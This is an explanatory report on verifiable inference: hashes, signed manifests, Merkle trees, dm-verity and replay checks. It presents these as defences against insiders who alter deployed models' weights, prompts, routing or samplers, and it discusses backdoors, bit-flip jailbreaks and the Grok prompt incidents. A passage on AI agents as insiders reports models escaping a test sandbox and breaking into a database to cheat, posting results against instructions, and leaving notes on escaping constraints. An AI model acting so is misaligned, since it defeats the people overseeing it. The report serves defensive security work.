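# Verifiable inference as protection against insider threats and tampering with deployed AI models

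## What verifiable inference is and what it protects

Verifiable inference is any method of checking that an output came from a stated AI model, run as specified. Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) define the task as confirming that a text came from "a specific model running correct inference", and not from a process that was tampered with, swapped or faulty for some other reason. The field has not settled on a name. Anthropic, an AI developer with its own project under way, switched from "provable inference" to "inference verification" in the October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

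A developer usually tests a language model at length before releasing it, but the tests apply only to one set of files run with one set of settings. Once the model is deployed, nothing in an ordinary service proves that its output comes from the files that passed the tests. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the client cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the operator has stored the model at lower numerical precision than advertised, or whether the server cut the answer short. The operator can know little more than the client. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely next words from appearing, so that some English prompts drew answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug was accidental, and it went undetected for weeks. Someone who meant to alter the model secretly would presumably choose a change that is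 harder to spot.

### From a request to an answer

A language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights, by Solberg's count. If someone replaces the file, the service runs a different model under the same name.

The program reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

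pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and a larger T spreads it more evenly.

Next the program draws one token at random from those probabilities. Computers make such draws from a seed, a number that fixes all the "random" choices that follow from it. One common procedure, which Rinberg and colleagues set out, turns the seed and the token's position into a number u between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities in order, and picks the first token at which the running total exceeds u. Suppose the candidates after "The cat" are "sat" (0.6), "slept" (0.3) and "sang" (0.1), and the seed gives u = 0.72. The running total is 0.6 after "sat", which falls short, and 0.9 after "slept", so the program writes "slept".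 With the same seed it would write "slept" again. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one, until it reaches a token that marks the end. (Some serving software instead adds noise derived from the seed to each score and takes the highest, which is just as repeatable.)

The seed makes close checking possible. Solberg writes an honest answer as y = F(W, x, r), where the output y depends only on the weights W, the prompt x and the seed r. Anyone who has all three can work out the correct y. Without the seed, many answers would be legitimate, and a checker could judge only whether the model might have written the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that when a verifier repeated the provider's work using the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Honest runs still differ a little because of how computers round and add numbers.

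An answer depends on more than the weights, though. A user's request usually arrives at an API server, which handles traffic between users and the service. Software may then wrap the request in a template and add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user never sees. The inference server, a machine whose processors hold the weights, generates the answer, which returns to the user through the API server. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, therefore includes the templates, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule in the model's configuration, alongside the weights. Likewise, a company's approved release is the exact set of weights, code, prompts and settings that it tested and authorised for deployment. If someone alters the system prompt, the deployed system no longer matches that release, even if the weights are unchanged.

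### Hashes, signatures and the gap they leave

Two standard computer security tools, hash functions and digital signatures, provide part of this protection. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice changing even one digit of the file changes the string. A developer can therefore record the hash of its approved weights and later check a file against it. The system in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) identifies changed weights this way, using the common SHA-256 function. For a digital signature, the holder of a private key uses it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key signed the message and that the message has not changed since.

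Neither tool shows which model produced a given answer. The hash describes a file on disk, but the server may have loaded a different one. Sharif, in an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, points out that Sigstore, a tool for signing software, covers model files at rest but not the answers, and that TLS, the encryption behind secure web traffic, protects a model file only while it travels. Having the server sign each answer together with its model's hash doesn't solve the problem, because an intruder who controls the server can have it sign anything. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, considers this arrangement and says that it "does not prevent a compromised server from running a different model". Song similarly objects that signed receipts are statements by the party under suspicion. A signature can still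 show that nobody edited the answer after it left the server.

Evidence is still needed to connect the hash of the approved weights to the text the user received. The party that supplies this evidence is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier.

### Integrity, secrecy and uptime

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means keeping the weights, training data and users' conversations secret, and attackers typically breach it by stealing the weights. Availability means keeping the service running, which an attacker can prevent by, for example, disrupting a data centre. Integrity means freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. The paper's example of an integrity breach is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off.

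Verifiable inference protects integrity. It does not keep a server running, and it cannot detect a thief who copies the weights and otherwise leaves the service alone. It helps protect confidentiality in one case, when a thief smuggles the weights out inside the model's answers. The thief has to alter the answers to do this, and Rinberg and colleagues designed their scheme for that case.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity is the neglected one of the three aims. Outages cost revenue, so companies guard against them without prompting, and the research organisation RAND has a framework for preventing the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne found nothing equivalent for integrity. Their subject is wider than verifiable inference, which checks outputs and so covers only the period after a model's release. They also want to protect the training data and the training machines, and they regard poisoned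 training data as the main route of attack.

### What a passed check establishes

A successful check establishes that an output came from a specific approved release. Its main use is to make test results for that release carry over to the live service. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, makes this point in its report on *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on the verification of AI development. It says an auditor could learn whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

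Verifiable inference does not establish that the approved model is safe or that its answers are honest. If someone poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, the backdoor is part of the approved weights, and every answer it produces will pass verification. Banerjee and Aarne warn that such poisoning can bias a model while "leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme guards against a tampered server that leaks the weights, but not against a model whose intended behaviour is to reveal them. Song adds that a proof cannot establish that what an outside tool returned to the model is true, and does not prevent the model from cutting its reasoning short under the approved prompt.

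Exactly what a check proves also matters, and it varies between systems. Anthropic's prototype FlashProve attaches a cryptographic proof to a reply, but Solberg notes that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, whereas a Sable proof also covers the rule for stopping. *Seal, Then Sample* proves a repeat run in simplified arithmetic, which "is not evidence that an earlier native floating-point execution took place". The x and y in the formula must also be the request the user sent and the answer the user receives. If an intruder edits the request before anyone records it, or edits the answer after the verifier gets its copy, the check can pass even though the user receives something the developer never intended.

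A failed check does not prove an attack. Rinberg and colleagues expect their check to flag ordinary bugs too, which they consider a second reason to run it.

### Distrustful customers and distrustful developers

Most of the literature aims to protect customers from a provider that might cut corners to save money. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) considers clients of a cloud service who have no guarantee that the intended model produced their answers and cannot feasibly rerun it themselves. Song lists ways a provider could do this: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower precision, skipping layers, truncating the conversation, or returning a cached answer to an earlier request. Karvonen and colleagues give the worry some basis by citing a comparison of companies serving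 the model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics about tool use.

A developer may also distrust parts of its own organisation. An insider, meaning a person or AI agent who misuses legitimate access, may want users to get something other than the approved release, and an intruder with stolen credentials has the same access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes that a provider could route a request to a cheaper model, or someone with access to the inference server could tamper with the stream of tokens, and the reply would seem competent either way. Anthropic lists detecting a compromised server as one of four uses for FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

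A check has to catch different changes when the suspect is a saboteur rather than a provider cutting costs. A provider that wants to save substantial money has to alter a large share of the computation, and Song's system relies on this. At its default thresholds, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass, and Song explicitly excludes small edits made to an answer after the provider has run the full computation. Those limits are reasonable for a customer who fears getting less than he paid for. But a saboteur isn't trying to save money and may want to alter only one line in one piece of generated code. Detection rates from the customer's setting therefore can't be assumed to hold for sabotage, because a method that reliably detects a coarser copy of the model across thousands of tokens may still miss a single edited answer.

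In another respect, verification is easier for the developer than for an API client. Song observes that rerunning the model with the same seed works when the verifier holds the weights, the full text of the conversation and the seed, "which a closed-weight API client never does". The developer already holds the weights and can arrange to keep the text and the seed. Its verifier can be a separate machine inside the same company with a copy of the approved release, so there is no need for elaborate cryptography to hide the weights from it.

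The evidence comes from three types of methods. In recomputation, the verifier reruns a recorded request on a trusted copy of the model and compares the results. Some variants also compare fingerprints, which are compressed records of the model's internal values. With attested hardware, the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. In the design of *Attestable Audit* (2026), that software also hashes the loaded weights and adds the hash to the evidence. With cryptographic proofs, the prover attaches a file to an answer, and a verifier can check the file without the weights. Recomputation requires a trusted copy of the model, attested hardware requires trust in the chip's maker, and proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer to compute than the answers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

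The developer has the advantage of holding the weights but faces an attacker who starts inside. A dishonest provider cannot normally change the result of a check on a customer's computer, but an employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, may have rights over the systems that do the developer's checking. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls every message leaving the inference server. They also assume that the verification server is honest, that nobody can rewrite the log of requests, answers and seeds unnoticed, and that the attacker can neither predict nor influence the random choice of entries to recheck. In a real company, somebody administers the server, the log and the random selection, and the scheme protects against that person only as far as the company has separated the verifier from everyone who runs the service. Rinberg and colleagues treat the degree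 of separation as adjustable, from ordinary access controls to a verification server with no network connection.

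## Who could alter a deployed model, and at which points

A developer has to know who might attack, and where, to keep its verifier out of an attacker's reach. The attacker's aim also matters because it largely determines how soon anyone notices. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two aims. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. In model subversion, the attacker embeds malicious behaviour so that the model serves the attacker's interests.

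They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because performance monitoring and standard capability tests pick it up. Subversion varies a great deal. A systematic political slant is the mildest form, since an evaluator can find it by asking about politics many times. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. One of their examples is a coding model that writes subtly vulnerable code only when the context suggests a US government project. They worry most about a "sophisticated secret loyalty", in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. When they wrote, they judged that models could not yet do this but might soon.

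Banerjee and Aarne apply the terms "sabotage" and "subversion" mainly to poisoned training data, but they also loosely fit attacks after release. For example, loading a lower-precision copy of the weights is sabotage, while adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt is subversion.

### The points of attack

Before a model runs, the serving software copies its weights from storage into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. The software may also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without changing the main weights file. In the common low-rank design, the server replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096 by 16 B and a 16 by 4,096 A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A hash of the main weights file stays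 correct whichever adapter the server loads.

A router selects a model for each incoming request. The serving code then adds the system prompt, and after the model runs, the sampling code uses its logits to pick each token of the output. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages.

| Point | Possible change | Access needed | Visible effect | Checks that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
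| Stored weights | Edit the file or replace it with another model | Write access to model storage or the release process | Poor answers after a crude edit; perhaps nothing after a careful replacement | Hash comparison before loading; replay check; cryptographic proof |
| Weights in accelerator memory | Change values after loading | Control of the inference server, or a program sharing the chip | Anything from no effect to nonsense | Replay check; cryptographic proof |
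| Adapter | Add, remove or swap one | Permission to change the serving configuration | A shift in tone, or new behaviour on some subjects | Hash or attestation that covers adapters; replay check with the approved adapters |
| System prompt | Add or delete instructions | Permission to edit prompts | Odd answers if the instruction is blunt; little if it is subtle | Hash of the prompt; replay check with the approved prompt |
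| Serving code and sampler | Alter templates, stopping rules or the choice of tokens | Write access to the code, or administrator rights on the server | Truncated or strange text, or fluent text with different word choices | Attestation of the loaded software; replay check with the same seed |
| Routing | Send some requests to another model | Control of the API server or routing rules | A change in style, speed or willingness to refuse | Replay check, if the log includes the request; attestation or proof attached to each answer |
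| Answer in transit | Edit or replace the finished text | Control of a machine that handles the text unencrypted | Usually nothing the user could recognise | Signature checked on the user's side; comparison of delivered text with the log |

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to the weights as a lower priority because crude ones are easy to find. Setting many weights to zero leaves the zeros in the file. Adding random noise sharply raises the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), which developers routinely record for each saved version during training. That argument is weaker after release, because a server answering customers has no loss curve to compare against. A crude edit might then be noticed only through complaints or a scheduled test.

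They are more concerned about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. A well-made substitute could pass ordinary quality tests. They prefer to defend against this by signing each saved version of the weights and comparing its hash at every stage.

A hash of the stored file does not protect the copy in memory, however. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to under 1% by flipping a single bit in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card. Operators would probably notice sabotage on that scale within minutes. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues came closer to subversion by flipping at most 25 bits to make language models comply with harmful requests that they normally refuse. Both are laboratory results, not attacks on commercial services, but they show that the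 running model can be altered while the file on disk remains correct. An attested server that hashes its weights on loading would also miss a later change. A replay check runs on a different machine, so it can catch the change if it happens to test an affected answer.

Whether the verifier detects an altered system prompt depends on how it rebuilds the input. In Solberg's formula y = F(W, x, r), the system prompt is part of the input, x. If an attacker has added an instruction to the prompt and the verifier copies all of x from the server's log, it reproduces the altered answer exactly and reports a match. To detect the change, the verifier has to take only the user's message from the log and supply the approved system prompt, templates and adapters itself.

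A tampered sampler is difficult to spot by reading its output. In the earlier example, the seed gave u = 0.72 and the program wrote "The cat slept". A tampered program could instead write "The cat sang", which had a 10% probability under the model. No reader would object to that sentence, and it would pass a test of whether the model could plausibly have written it. A verifier with the seed can see that u = 0.72 selects "slept", not "sang".

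A routing attack may not require the attacker to build anything, because the company may already hold a model that would be dangerous in public hands. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that researchers who evaluate models often use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. An attacker who controls the router could direct chosen requests to such a model, and those requests might never reach the server that keeps the log. To catch this, the developer needs to record traffic at a point that every request passes, or at least compare the number of answers delivered with the number logged.

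The prompt and the routing rules are probably the easiest of these points for an insider to reach. Companies change them often and for ordinary reasons, so many people may have permission to edit them, and one more edit attracts little attention. Releasing new weights draws more attention, and fewer people can do it.

### The people and agents with access

Banerjee and Aarne consider an integrity attack by an employee moderately likely. Employees know the internal systems and the gaps in monitoring, but they risk prosecution. If a foreign government is involved, the US Economic Espionage Act covers the case. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested that law against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

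Junior engineers often have hands-on access to weights and code. Executives have less, but they can override security controls and influence internal reviews, so Banerjee and Aarne think they deserve particular scrutiny. Verification does little to protect against an executive who can change the definition of the approved release, because the altered system then counts as approved and passes every check.

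An employee recruited or coerced by a government has the same access as any other employee and can also draw on the government's resources. An employee working alone would have to produce a convincing substitute model himself, whereas a state could train one in its own facilities and need the employee only to swap it in. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers on AI integrity and list recruiting insiders as one way to gain access.

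Outsiders have broken into AI companies' internal systems. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. In late October, the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. The report doesn't mention the intruders altering anything in either case.

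Being able to read code is also very different from being able to change what a server runs. OpenAI told Reuters that its main repository does not contain model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. But people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see details of many unrelated projects, and that staff often modified internal tools without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews those tools regularly.

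Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary cybercriminals because stealing weights or demanding a ransom pays better than corrupting a model. They mention stock-market manipulation through biased AI advice as a possible exception but think it is too difficult to attract them.

Data-centre staff can physically reach the machines, including disks, cables and memory, and often work for a cloud provider rather than the developer. They have little reason to have access to prompts or source code. Encrypting the stored weights, which RAND lists as a deployment-stage control, limits what they can do with a disk, but it helps less once a server has decrypted the weights to use them. Attested hardware is also known to be vulnerable to physical access.

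AI agents are the newest kind of insider. Transformer describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models without guardrails escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. In the other, an unreleased model publicly posted its benchmark results despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints.

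None of these agents altered a deployed model, but many agents now have the access to try. Anthropic reported in June that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, which is one of the points in the table. Even an agent with no goals of its own could be dangerous, because a malicious employee could direct it. A replay check works the same way whether a person or an agent made the change. But if agents also maintain the verifier, the developer has to restrict them to either the verifier or the system it checks, as it would with human staff.

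### RAND's scale of attacker strength

RAND (2024) summarises a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues that sorts attackers into five categories and defines a security level to stop each one. Security Level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 opportunistic professionals, and SL3 organised cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, and SL5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

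The study estimates how likely each category of attacker is to succeed with 38 attack methods. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine-learning software, while the strongest state would have more than 80%. The study's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to use the weights, and running an insider-threat programme. None of these measures was widely used in 2024, although the researchers thought companies could introduce all of them within a year.

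A disgruntled employee belongs at level 3. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service fits better at level 4 or 5, because the service can supply tools and money that an employee acting alone lacks. AI agents have no fixed level, since it presumably depends on their skills and on what the company lets them access.

*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published by RAND on 25 August, sets out 262 security controls adapted from a standard catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible, and a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The number of controls gives some idea of how much work it takes to resist a capable insider, even before a developer plans for hostile states.

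RAND designed the scale for theft, and it only partly covers tampering. Copying weights requires read access, while replacing them requires write access. Limiting the number of copies and authorised people helps against both. But an attacker could also tamper with the system prompt, the routing rules or the answer in transit, none of which are weights. A company could in principle protect its weights to level 3 and still let any engineer edit the prompt. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to research secrets, with 44 attack vectors, but it too is about keeping information secret.

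### Public cases

The clearest public case of tampering with a deployed chatbot involved the system prompt. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI traced the behaviour to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the review process for prompt changes.

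Users discovered the problem. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, with documenting it first. The answers stopped within a few hours, and xAI gave its explanation more than a day later. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a 24-hour monitoring team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

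This was xAI's second such admission that year. In February someone had changed the prompt to stop Grok from naming Donald Trump and the company's owner, Elon Musk, as leading sources of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. An insider who makes such a change may mean no harm. In a since-deleted post reproduced in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025), xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it.

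A replay check with the approved prompt would probably have failed on almost any answer that Grok gave on the morning of 14 May, because the extra instruction was part of the input even when the user asked about baseball. Nobody would have had to read the answers to detect the change. This assumes that the person who evaded the review could not also change the verifier's copy of the approved prompt. The check would have saved a few hours at most, since the instruction was so blunt that users noticed quickly. It would help more against a subtle instruction that affected few answers.

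Events in July 2025 exposed a limit of xAI's remedy of publishing Grok's prompts. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions. Willison found that wording xAI blamed for the behavior did not appear in the history of its published prompts. xAI updated those prompts by hand, and Willison recommended automatic updates. That would help, but readers would still have to trust xAI that its servers use the published prompt. If xAI had itself approved the July wording, verification would have passed all the offensive answers.

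In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects a change outside the prompt, either fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or an adjustment to the output probabilities. An ordinary model update could also explain the difference, and outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

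In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It denied any effect on its commercial services and called reports of losses above $10 million greatly exaggerated. Verifiable inference would not have helped, because the intern interfered before there was a finished model to check.

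In the October 2026 case against an OpenAI engineer, prosecutors have not accused him of tampering with a model. He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications. Staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, though prosecutors have said that more serious charges may follow.

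Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly encouraged him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors have not publicly established that the Saudi government took part. OpenAI said it had no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, in a statement quoted in Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that by 3 December he was free on a $1 million bond, which prosecutors were asking a judge to revoke. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

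Theft by insiders is better documented than tampering. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice. He is not known to have changed any model.

Public cases of altered weights are very rare, and there appears to be no confirmed case of an insider or intruder secretly changing the weights of a commercial model already in service. The nearest example that Banerjee and Aarne give is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. This backdoor was introduced during DeepSeek's own training rather than by changing the finished weights.

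Attackers may have had little reason to alter weights, because changing a prompt is easier and stolen data is worth more. Some may also have altered weights without anyone noticing. The Grok changes became public because users could see their effects in the answers, but users might not notice a careful change to the weights. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, and it cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

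## Fixing the approved model with hashes and signatures

A verifier can recognise an altered system only if it has a trustworthy record of the approved one. When the developer authorises a release, it creates this record by hashing the weights and every other file that affects the answers, listing the hashes in a release manifest, and having one or more people sign the manifest. The servers and the verifier use the same manifest as their reference.

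Testing a model's behaviour is no substitute for checking its hash or signature, because the tests don't establish which model it is. For this reason, Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint guidance on models whose weights anyone can download advises companies to confirm where a file came from before testing it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

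### What the manifest lists

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains a list of the model's files with their hashes and a digital signature over the whole list. The list can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model.

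*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature over the whole list of file hashes instead of a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, a server could combine validly signed files from different releases into a system that nobody had tested. To check a release, the server verifies the signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the list, and any mismatch invalidates the release.

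A deployed service needs a longer list than a model that people download, because more of the system is in the developer's hands. A full manifest might look like this:

| Component | What the manifest records |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the files, their numerical precision, and the hash of the source weights if this is a converted copy |
| Adapters | Hash of each adapter the server may load, or an explicit "none" |
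| Tokenizer | Hash of its vocabulary and rules |
| Prompts | Hash of the system prompt and templates, with blanks for details such as the date |
| Serving code | Version, hash and build settings |
| Sampling | Temperature, method of choosing tokens, stopping rule, and the rule for generating seeds |

The seed changes with every request, so the manifest fixes the rule for generating it. None of this requires a new signing format. Google (2025), which helped develop the OMS software, says that it signs a whole folder. A developer can therefore save the prompts and settings as text files in the same folder as the weights.

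A manifest that covers only the weights leaves out much of what an insider could change. Grok's weights, for example, could have passed a hash check throughout its prompt incident in May 2025. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the output of fifteen language and vision-language systems by changing only the templates and configuration around the model. They conclude that defences aimed at the weights or the prompts do not cover this risk, and they propose software that verifies the template code while the service is running. A server that compares the templates and configuration with a signed manifest would also detect changes made after signing.

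Covering the prompts means signing them again after every change, and companies change them often. If approval takes days, staff will look for ways around it. A developer could give prompts a faster approval process than weights, but an attacker would then probably use the faster process too.

### How a Merkle tree works

An ordinary hash of a very large file is inconvenient, because a computer has to read the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets it check one part at a time. With four blocks of data, b₁ to b₄, and a hash function H, the developer builds the tree as follows:

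1. Hash each block separately, so that h₁ = H(b₁), h₂ = H(b₂), and so on.
2. Join neighbouring hashes end to end and hash each pair, which gives h₁₂ = H(h₁‖h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃‖h₄).
3. Repeat until only one hash remains, the root: H(h₁₂‖h₃₄).

The manifest only needs to include the root. To check b₃, a computer hashes it, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂ to get the root. It needs only those two extra hashes and doesn't have to read the other three blocks. If even one bit of b₃ has changed, the result won't match the root. An attacker can't hide the change by supplying a false h₄ or h₁₂ without breaking the hash function.

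A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 1 TB, or about 244 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so reaching a single root takes 28 levels (2²⁸ is about 268 million, the first power of two above 244 million). A computer that knows the root can therefore check any block with 28 additional hashes, which take up 896 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash.

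Checking a random sample of blocks would take even less computation, but it protects poorly against small changes. If an attacker has altered one block out of 244 million, checking a million random blocks has about a 0.4% chance of finding it. In general, for a fixed chance of detection, the number of checks has to grow in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of blocks and m the number altered (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). Small changes can matter, as PrisonBreak showed with a handful of bit flips, so the server should check every block it loads.

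### Checking each block as the server reads it

Linux includes a component, dm-verity, that does this automatically. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, it sits between a read-only disk and the programs that use it. When a program requests a block, dm-verity hashes the block and checks the result against the hash tree, up to the root. If the hashes match, the program gets the data. Otherwise, the read fails.

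dm-verity uses a wider tree than the one above. Each 4,096-byte hash block holds 128 hashes, so 1 TB of weights needs four levels instead of 28. The hashes total about 7.9 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights.

Tinfoil, a vendor of AI hosting on secure hardware, built its open-source tool Modelwrap around dm-verity. Tinfoil (2026) explains that Modelwrap packs the weights and configuration into a read-only disk image, builds the hash tree and gives the root hash to the server's operating system as a startup setting. The hardware includes that setting in its signed statement about what it has loaded, so a customer can confirm the root hash. The operating system does the checking, so the serving software needs no changes.

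In Tinfoil's own benchmarks, the storage overhead was about 0.8%, which agrees with the arithmetic. Preparing the 554 GB Kimi K2 model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and the company does this once per release. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer, so a five-minute start would take nine minutes. Answers are no slower, because dm-verity is not used once the weights are in the accelerator's memory.

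Modelwrap checks each block as it is read. This prevents an attack that a single signature check would allow, in which someone who controls the host machine alters the disk after the check but before the model loads.

But some dm-verity settings weaken the check. One option logs corrupted blocks but still lets programs read them. Another checks each block only the first time it is read, which, according to the documentation, misses tampering that happens while the system is running. The approved configuration therefore needs to specify how these options are set.

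The server must also get the root hash from a source it can trust. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running models locally, points out that a hash comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected hash. If an insider can replace both the weights and the expected root hash, the altered weights will pass the check. Linux can guard against this by requiring a valid signature on the root hash, as long as the insider cannot add his own signing key to the list the server accepts.

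Companies have adopted model signing faster than signature checking, but a signature offers no protection if the server also loads unsigned models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with the same software but calls the feature experimental. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that server-side enforcement was still manual.

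### Quantised and fine-tuned versions

Developers rarely serve only one version of a model. Many quantise the weights, storing each with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Others fine-tune them for a particular use. Either process produces a new file with a new hash, so the original model's manifest entry cannot be used to check it.

Each version also needs its own tests. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. An insider could exploit this by serving a quantised version that the company made but never approved.

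CoSAI therefore wants a new signature after any retraining, fine-tuning or quantisation. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives the example of a version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model that has its own signature. The version is tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", for its 16-bit number format and a bug fix. The number of signatures needed can grow quickly, as Liu and Tsai found a publisher that offered 23 quantised versions of one small Qwen model.

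A signature on a quantised file shows who made it, but not that they made it faithfully from the approved weights. Whoever quantises the model could insert a backdoor and sign the result. Someone else can rule this out by repeating the conversion and obtaining an identical file.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders could do this for GGUF, a popular format for running models on local machines. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 were in scope. None included enough information about how the publisher had built the files for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. The missing information included the compiler, the processor type and the settings for floating-point arithmetic.

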